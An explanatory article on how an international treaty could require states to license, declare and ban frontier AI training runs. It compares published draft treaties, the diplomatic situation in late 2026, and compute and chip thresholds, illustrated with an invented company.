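# Treaty obligations requiring states to license, declare and restrict frontier AI development

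## How a treaty between states can bind private AI developers

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of it. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed treaties under which each state would license the companies on its territory, report large training projects and computing facilities to an international organization, and make the most dangerous development a crime. As of December 2026, no treaty in force imposes these duties. A basic difficulty in drafting one is that treaties are agreements between governments, while the developers are mostly private companies.

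### What the duties apply to

A frontier developer is a company or institution that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is any computation that sets or changes those parameters, including both the long first computation and later ones such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model further on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the parameters to raise the score.

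Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Frontier runs take so many that the totals are written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶, a one followed by 26 zeros. Only large numbers of specialized processors, called AI chips, can do that much arithmetic in a reasonable time. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. At full speed, 20,000 H100s would take 58 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Large clusters achieve closer to half speed, at which the run would take nearly four months. Computing capacity is also measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

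Lawyers care about quantities such as the number of chips because officials can count them. Chips take up floor space, draw power and leave purchase records, but nobody can tell from outside a building how capable a model will be.

### From the treaty text to the company

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the standard statement of the rules on treaties, each party must perform a treaty in good faith, and a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. These rules do not cover companies, and international law does not normally attribute a company's conduct to its home state. If a treaty contained only the sentence "No Party shall conduct a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP," a government laboratory that exceeded the limit would put its state in breach, but a private company would not. The company's government could argue that it had done nothing wrong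 by failing to stop the run.

A treaty can reach private developers by obliging each party to control the people and companies under its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to make chemical weapons and also requires them to forbid it to everyone on their territory, with criminal penalties. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) requires states to authorize and continually supervise what private bodies do in space, which is one reason a private rocket company needs a government license. If a draft AI treaty restricts only what states themselves do, its most basic defect is that it does not reach private developers.

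Even a well-worded text reaches a company only through several further steps, and it can stall at each of them.

Governments first negotiate and sign the text. Signing commits a state only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state formally consents to the treaty's duties by ratifying it. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. The British government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and the drafters choose how many and sometimes which ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) is still not in force because it names 44 states that must all ratify it, and some never have. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would run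 the same risk, while one that did not could enter into force without the countries where the developers are.

Next the legislature passes a statute that turns the state's duty into a duty on persons. In a federation, part of that law may lie below the national level. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), for example, comes from legislators who sponsored state laws on frontier AI. The statute has to create or name a national authority to license developers, collect their reports and answer to the international body. Without staff and money for that authority, the statute goes unenforced. Finally the company obeys, or faces fines, closure or prosecution in the courts of its own country. Other treaty parties have no claim against the company, so they take their complaint to its government.

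The domestic step can work quickly when a statute already exists. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely out of service for several weeks to comply with US export controls. No treaty was involved, and Fortune described the administration's restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, but the episode showed that a frontier developer will withdraw a product when national law requires it.

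### Where treaties take direct effect, and where they need a statute

Legal systems differ in whether a ratified treaty automatically becomes domestic law. In Britain, a treaty becomes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. Dutch courts apply a treaty provision directly, even over a conflicting statute, if its wording can bind everyone. China's constitution does not settle the question, and Chinese practice varies by field of law.

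The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but American courts distinguish treaties they can apply directly from those that first require legislation from Congress. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce that judgment without an act of Congress. Texas then executed Medellín, one of the group, leaving the United States in breach of its international obligation even though Texas had broken no rule that an American court would enforce.

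The contrast matters less than it seems for the duties at issue here. Even a Dutch judge cannot apply the sentence "each Party shall establish a licensing system", because it does not specify where a company must apply or on what terms. Criminal courts need an offense and a penalty that the law has defined in advance, and American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. Nearly every party would therefore need a statute. A drafter should ask whether each state passes that statute before it ratifies, as Britain normally does, or ratifies first and leaves a period in which it owes the duty but has no means of performing it.

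### License, declare, prohibit: one developer's year

Larkfield, an invented company, owns 20,000 H100 chips in a state that has joined an invented treaty. Runs above the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must be recorded and overseen, and runs above its prohibition threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP are banned. Both thresholds are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Larkfield plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A covered activity is unlawful without a license from the national authority, so the company must apply before it starts. The authority might want to see how Larkfield will protect the model from theft, which dangerous abilities it will test for, and who can stop the run. It can refuse the license or attach conditions. If Larkfield starts without a license, it breaks the law even if the model turns out harmless. Washington chose a voluntary arrangement instead in June 2026. According to *The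 U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a presidential order told agencies to design a framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. A developer can stay out of that framework without breaking the law.

A declaration is a report that the state must make to the international body, so the company contributes only indirectly. Larkfield tells its national authority the planned size of the training run, the dates, the site and the number of chips. The authority checks the figures and passes them on. If Larkfield understates its chips and domestic officials don't notice, its government has filed a false declaration and is answerable for it internationally. The statute therefore needs to give officials a right to inspect, as well as require companies to report. A government laboratory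 with the same chips would have to report the same information.

The following year Larkfield wants to do a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the prohibition threshold. No safety plan can make the run lawful, and the state must be ready to prosecute. Larkfield's own chips, running at half speed, would take more than six years to finish it, so the company would have to buy or rent many more, possibly in a country outside the treaty. Whether its directors would then commit a crime at home depends on how far the statute applies abroad, which the drafters have to decide in advance.

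Negotiators settle which duties the states owe one another, and they need engineers to help, because a number wrong by a factor of ten would change who the treaty covers. Legislative drafters in each country turn those duties into offenses, powers and forms. Parliamentary committees, ministry lawyers, regulators and the companies' own lawyers review the drafts for wording that no court could apply. Negotiators and drafters can start from full treaty texts that researchers have published, such as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals.

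### Why a state would want the treaty at all

A state can license its own companies through ordinary domestic law, without other states' agreement. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to do so immediately. He also asked for other measures within ordinary domestic law, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm and a halt to the most dangerous development, in particular of AI systems that improve themselves.

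The case for a treaty rests on competition between states. Fortune described a long-held belief that a pause in AI development would give China the advantage, and noted that some experts favor a deal modeled on nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. Under such a deal, each government would restrict its own developers in exchange for its rivals doing the same, with some way to check that they do.

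One objection is that treaties take a long time. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, cites the UN's work on cyber security. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, and the output of its permanent successor is still not binding. The author, a defense and technology policy adviser, would prefer binding national law wherever frontier laboratories operate, with agreed thresholds, incident reporting and verification added on top. The warning about pace is fair, but the licensing statute and the criminal offense look much the same with or without a treaty, so drafting them is still useful if negotiations fail. The declaration, however, has no purpose until some body exists to receive it.

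### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The broadest agreement so far is a political statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September 2026 with the leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. It stayed open for endorsement, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

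The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, but they name no authority that could refuse permission. They ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, which are made after something has gone wrong, whereas a declaration is made before a training run. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, though convening states falls well short of prohibiting anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the Call does not bind anyone, set up an agency or specify the thresholds.

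The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and neither did India, Japan or South Korea, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The Indian Express article describes China as the only country besides the United States with frontier capability. If that is right, a treaty among the signatories alone would reach hardly any frontier developer through its home government.

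The United States has rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", the administration's word for AI, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He added that American representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. This position allows national laws but not a common duty to pass them. Three weeks earlier, a White House official said Washington would press members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). China is more open, at least in form.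 The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China nevertheless agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the Tribune's article, neither side had defined an incident or said what notice it would owe the other.

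Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump said the next day that the two would do "some joint guardrails", but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they were or when negotiations would begin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete point, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Because armed forces belong to the state, a government can keep such a promise without licensing companies, requiring reports from them or creating new offenses. The promise therefore gives treaty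 drafters very little evidence of whether either government would accept duties that reach OpenAI or its Chinese counterparts.

G20 leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists AI under innovation on the agenda of a summit centered on deregulation. The group's foreign ministers ended their October meeting without a joint text, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, from The Rio Times' automated newsroom. Nothing in the preparations suggests that the summit will produce binding AI duties. In 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of the main AI companies, called for an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). That deadline falls about two weeks after the summit.

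On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI during the British presidency in 2027, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists the four safeguards he wants: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Leaders would adopt the text in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute expects to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami meeting. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from the technology companies and a very tight timetable.

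Burnham has not described the compact as a treaty, and G20 leaders normally make political commitments that no parliament ratifies. Britain plans to seek the international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the leaders adopted the compact as a political commitment, a British developer in Larkfield's position would have no new legal duty until Parliament passed the statute that the government had put off.

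## Choosing a starting text: what the published draft treaties require of states

No existing treaty gives drafters a suitable text to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention's article on risk and impact applies to AI systems in general and does not single out the most capable models, so the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it took on no duty specific to those models. The draft treaties that target frontier developers were written by researchers and campaigners and have no official standing.

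### Who wrote the drafts, and for what

Tolga Bilge wrote the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of two drafts from 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, describes its main provision, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that alone would develop models above a certain size. Bilge also wanted the laboratory to study alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

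The other is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, or the Miotti draft. Miotti (2023), who worked at the AI company Conjecture, published it in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* as a template for governments that want a worldwide ban on AI training above a set amount of computation. Its fourteen short articles draw on principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's text.

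Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory and the independent researcher Samuel Martin proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in the 2025 review, after comparing the proposals published since 2023. The treaty is called conditional because it would let development above a certain size continue unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. The proposal lists provisions but has no articles, so a drafter who chose it would have to write the treaty text from scratch.

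The most detailed text is the MIRI draft, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accompanies the agreement's text with a commentary and precedents, mostly from arms control. It starts from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft therefore aims for a halt, perhaps for decades, until someone can build such systems safely.

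Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, had returned to the subject a month earlier with *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). He argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on a "trust but verify" basis. His article contains no treaty text, so a drafter who likes his approach still has to work from the 2023 version.

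### One training run under four drafts

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with 20,000 H100 chips, plans a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its chips would take about 14 hours at half speed. That is a small run for a frontier developer, but the drafts set low limits, and they differ sharply on who would decide whether it could go ahead.

Bilge's treaty would bar Larkfield from doing the run, because it reserves runs of that size for the joint laboratory. It also sets a higher limit that nobody may exceed. A national authority would mainly have to stop anyone else from doing runs in the laboratory's size range.

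The Miotti draft leaves the decision to Larkfield's own government. Article II obliges each state to ban models above an upper limit (initially 10²⁴ FLOP) and to regulate those between that limit and a much lower one. Developers of models in the regulated range "must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards." The draft gives examples, including information security and outside audits, but makes none of them compulsory and does not mention a license. Article XI makes each state responsible for its own regulations on developers whose work could threaten security. One government could therefore set up a licensing office with a hundred engineers while another asked only for a signed form, and both could claim to have complied.

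The draft provides for little international verification. Article V requires states to report large concentrations of chips to "relevant international authorities", but Article VI only commits them to negotiate the creation of an agency that would verify compliance. A state that suspects someone of building a highly dangerous system must tell the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any response.

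Article II bans possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them, and it has no exception for models that already exist. A state that ratified the text as it stands would have to end the use of all such models on its territory. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the MIRI draft, counts about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times Miotti's limit, as of 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4.

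Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Larkfield could start its training run without prior approval. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other places, would set the size of run at which duties begin. If Larkfield's run exceeded that size, the institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. Cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, would have to identify their customers and report how much capacity those customers use. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused.

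The proposal leaves unclear who has final authority to pause development. In their abstract, Scholefield, Martin and Barten give a network of institutes the authority to do so, but under their provisions states "bear ultimate responsibility" for pausing it. The drafter would have to decide what happens when the institutes see an unacceptable risk and the developer's government disagrees. According to the review, institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, because of access and security clearance, and the others would then have to accept their results. When the review appeared, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

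Under the MIRI draft, Larkfield would need written approval before starting the run from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the training site. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The rule applies in every member state, so a French or Indian company would also need both approvals. Larkfield's government would first report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's international secretariat. The secretariat keeps a list of permitted training techniques, may monitor the run and can order a pause. Above the upper limit, a run is unlawful unless the secretariat grants an exception for something it considers safe, such as medical technology. Either the United States or China can veto the exception.

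National authorities would still police the ban, move large clusters of chips into declared sites and enforce limits on AI research, for which MIRI says each state must create or empower a domestic agency. A national office could presumably also turn a company down before the inspectors arrived. But it could not by itself approve a run above the monitoring threshold, and approving runs is the main job of a licensing office. Scher and colleagues, unlike Miotti, would let people go on using existing models but would limit how much further training anyone could give them.

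| Draft | What each state must do | Who decides on a large run | International body | Main task of the national office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023) | Ban the largest runs and reserve a band below them for a joint laboratory | The joint laboratory | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Keep other developers below the limit |
| Miotti draft (2023) | Ban models above a limit, and human-level AI of any size; regulate a band below; report large chip stocks | Each state, under its own rules | An agency that states must still negotiate | Write and apply almost all the rules |
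| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Require audits and reports from cloud companies; pause work that is too risky | AI safety institutes, during development | Network of institutes, possibly with international inspectors | Enforce audits and pauses |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Ban the largest runs and some research; report smaller runs in advance; gather chips into monitored sites | American and Chinese inspectors, before the run | Two-member council and a technical secretariat | Report runs and enforce the bans |

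### American and Chinese control of the MIRI draft

An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the secretariat and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the secretariat's actions. Other states may join its debates by invitation but cannot vote. The two members may admit new ones but are not required to.

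Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement partly because they think a pause needs both the United States and China, and that neither will accept rules that others can change over its objection. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They also argue that a small council can amend the rules quickly when the technology changes. For Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, they suggest a side arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT.

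Because the council in the MIRI draft must agree to a challenge inspection by consensus, China could block one in China and the United States could block one in the United States. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for such inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and the state under suspicion has no vote. The MIRI draft's council also arbitrates disputes, so it could not rule against either of its two founding members without that member's agreement. Each would have to rely on its own satellites and spies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties of 1972. Scher and colleagues intend this, and the draft commits both powers to verification efforts of their own. A third country with weaker intelligence services gets much less assurance.

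They also compare the council with the NPT's Board of Governors, presumably meaning the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That board has 35 members and can decide by vote, so the comparison is weak. It better fits the council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It book website. That council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states, and a simple majority can order a challenge inspection. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, elects the ten and sets the budget.

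The website version also treats Larkfield differently. No American or Chinese inspector has to sign off on the run. A run counts as approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. The agency keeps information about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the secretariat in the paper passes the information to the American and Chinese governments. The website version would probably be harder for those two governments to sign but easier for most others.

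In the website version each party "shall not develop" superintelligence, while in the paper each party "does not develop" it. The paper keeps "shall" in some places, such as the duty to report runs. Treaty lawyers read "shall" as creating a legal duty, and governments usually avoid the word in documents they do not intend to be binding. A drafter who starts from the paper should restore "shall" throughout.

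### What the texts leave unwritten

Scher and colleagues leave much to annexes they have not written, including the exact definition of an AI chip, the list of chipmaking equipment, the methods for monitoring runs and factories, and the procedure for destroying old chips. They call their numbers guesses and concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. They also expect governments to split the contents among several agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons, with one treaty setting up the IAEA, another limiting the spread of weapons and others cutting arsenals. The website version's team admits that it is "not well-versed in international law."

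The Miotti draft has larger gaps because states only promise to negotiate the agency, a protocol for independent inspections and an end to the AI arms race. The NPT has contained a similar promise about nuclear disarmament since 1970, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. If the talks on the agency failed, the parties would be left with an annual conference in Geneva, a hotline and whatever measures each had chosen to enact.

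Scholefield, Martin and Barten do not specify the threshold, how to calculate it, or what counts as unacceptable risk. Institutes would settle the first two, so the rules could keep up with the technology, but a parliament would ratify the treaty without knowing which companies it covers.

The texts also differ on how the restrictions end. The agency Miotti proposes may lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, but let world leaders choose. A party can withdraw from their agreement on twelve months' notice, and during that time the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

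### Objections to the drafts as wholes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the most obvious objection to their agreement, which is that the political will for it does not exist. They write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They answer that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that governments can take smaller steps in the meantime. Miotti calls his own goal "a tall order" but replies that people said the same of nuclear nonproliferation, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison does not fully support his case, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons after the NPT opened for signature or without ever joining it, as Scher and colleagues note. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence anywhere as a failure.

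*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a different doubt, about the argument of the book behind the MIRI draft. Even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, a government should sign only if a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and states must conclude it now. The book argues for both claims "far less fully" than for the danger itself. Scher and colleagues say more about timing. They argue that nobody can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and that every year of delay spreads more chips to more places that inspectors would have to find. They say little about why a treaty should halt development rather than license it. Their main reason is that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body."

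The MIRI draft and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty disagree mainly over whether anyone can tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one, which licenses and audits depend on. *International Agreements on AI Safety* concedes that testing is an immature science and quotes Britain's institute as saying that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten respond that the institutes may also require a safety case, in which the developer has to prove with several kinds of evidence that risks stay below a set level, as other dangerous industries do. The institute would still have to judge that evidence. If institutes cannot do that for the most capable models, the Conditional treaty's condition is meaningless and the argument for an outright limit is strong. If they can, the MIRI draft gives up a great deal for safety that audits could provide with less sacrifice.

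Scher and colleagues list what their draft treaty would give up, including useful AI, the American lead, money, and some secrecy. They also respond to the charge that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, arguing that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology. This reply compares their treaty with an unregulated race. They do not compare it on this point with a treaty that relied on audits, which would need less surveillance.

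The MIRI draft is also weaker now than when it was published. Scher and colleagues thought it would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that better models could undermine it. The draft mainly limits training, and they write that if simply running a finished model could cause catastrophic harm, states would also need controls on its use, which would be more intrusive. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. That is well short of the catastrophe Scher and colleagues have in mind, but a drafter working now should at least consider rules on running the most capable existing models.

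Miotti's co-drafter made a milder criticism of their draft in a forum post, also titled *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, inviting others to strengthen the treaty and describe its limits on computation in more detail.

### Which text to start from

The choice depends first on how much control over AI development a government will give up. Washington's rejection of international control rules out Chinese inspectors with a veto over runs in American data centers, and is hard to reconcile with a joint laboratory. Of the four texts, only the Miotti draft lets each state set its own rules, and even under that draft Washington would have to accept talks about an agency. That freedom also makes the draft weak, because it gives a state little assurance about its rivals, which is the main reason to have a treaty.

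No published draft fully serves a government that wants to license its developers, declare their runs and ban the most dangerous ones. The best base is probably the MIRI draft, because its articles on definitions, reports and chips are specific enough for legislative drafters to turn into a statute. The drafter would replace the clause that gives American and Chinese inspectors the power to approve each run with a duty to license, and use the audits from the Conditional treaty as license conditions. The 15-seat council from the website version would suit most states better than the two-member council, but probably not the United States and China, the two that matter most.

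Borrowing in this way carries its own risk, because the parts of the MIRI draft depend on one another. Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as training because, by the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. A drafter who kept their limit but dropped the research ban could find after three years that a permitted training run produced a model that now takes 27 times as much computation. Lowering the limit regularly would address this, but somebody must have the power to do so without a new round of ratification.

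A government that wants to sign something soon may do better with the early steps that MIRI sketches toward its agreement than with the agreement itself. These steps are domestic tracking of AI chips, secure channels between senior officials, advance notice to each other of major training runs, and a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles the secure channels. Advance notice would depend on frontier developers reporting their runs to their own governments.

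## Setting the scope: which training runs and facilities the duties cover

A company can obey a duty to obtain a license or make a declaration only if it can tell in advance whether the duty covers it. Drafters therefore tie each duty to a trigger, a fact the company knows and officials can check. The main candidates are the amount of computation a training run uses, the number of chips in a cluster, the measured abilities of the model and the size of the developer. The published drafts rely mostly on computation, and their limits are low enough to cover many organizations besides the well-known companies.

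### Training limits in the published drafts

The MIRI draft would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training (training that follows a model's first long computation) and any further training of models older than the agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can try to limit how much people improve them. The Miotti draft regulates models above 10²¹ FLOP and, like the MIRI draft, bans them above 10²⁴.

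Computation suits a licensing law because a developer has to plan it before a run begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The amount of computation is also easier to prove. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no court could test for that. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the computation limits without authorization is aiming at superintelligence, so a government only has to prove the size of the run.

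Numerical caps have precedents in arms control, such as the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, but 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model as methods improve. Scher and colleagues partly allowed for this by setting their limit below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to become dangerous. The limit is also below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so its developer could not lawfully repeat that run. They set the monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP because models of that size had so far appeared harmless.

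### What counts as an operation

The bans at 10²⁴ FLOP in the two drafts are not equivalent, because the drafts use different methods to count operations. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise, and developers now do much of their training in the shorter formats. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting the others. Under a literal reading, a run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic contains no FLOP. If officials convert by length, four 8-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, and the ban applies to an 8-bit run from 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If they count every operation as one FLOP, it applies from 10²⁴.

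The MIRI draft counts either a run's 16-bit equivalent operations or its total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two, and a developer gains no extra allowance by switching to a shorter format. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would break the MIRI draft's ban but remain lawful under the Miotti draft, which converts by length and would count it as 5 × 10²³.

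The drafts also differ on which computation to count. Miotti bases the limits on the "compute required to develop" a system and defines compute to include running models as well as training them, so a strict official might count tests and failed experiments. The MIRI draft counts only training runs, including large automated searches for good settings. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into producing the model's attempts at a task rather than adjusting its parameters, and the MIRI definition does not state whether those attempts count. A final text should include them, or developers could leave much of their computation out of their totals.

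Developers could also get around the limits in Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft by splitting up their training, because the articles limit each run and have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Nine post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each stay below the limit but together total about eight times the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve them, since each is above the monitoring threshold. But runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP need no approval, and a hundred of those add up to 9 × 10²³. The simplest remedy is to add up all the training a model has received since its developer first created it.

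### From operations to chips and days

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones. At half its peak 8-bit speed, it completes 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 16 of them complete 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Those 16 chips would take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to complete 10²² operations, and two years to complete 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues use the same assumptions. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, including Larkfield's 20,000 chips, and counts each 8-bit operation as one operation.

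| H100 chips | 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti draft, regulation) | 10²² FLOP (MIRI draft, monitoring) | 10²³ FLOP (MIRI draft, post-training ban) | 10²⁴ FLOP (both drafts, ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 hours | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,024 | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 11 days |
| 20,000 (Larkfield) | 51 seconds | 8 minutes | 84 minutes | 14 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

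On these assumptions, a researcher with a single H100 could reach Miotti's lower limit in 12 days. The duty to show safeguards would then apply to university groups and some hobbyists, and the national authority would spend much of its time on people who pose little risk.

A training run on a cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the prohibition threshold in under three hours. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, which would be too late to stop such a run before it passes the threshold. Officials therefore need notice before a run begins at the largest sites, and some continuous check on what the chips there are doing.

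### Chip clusters as a trigger

The number of chips is the natural trigger for duties on facilities. The MIRI draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, if the chips are in one place, share fast connections or work together on a task. Three standard servers of eight H100s in one building would qualify. An owner with a set of chips below this limit could reach the monitoring threshold in a week without declaring anything, but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

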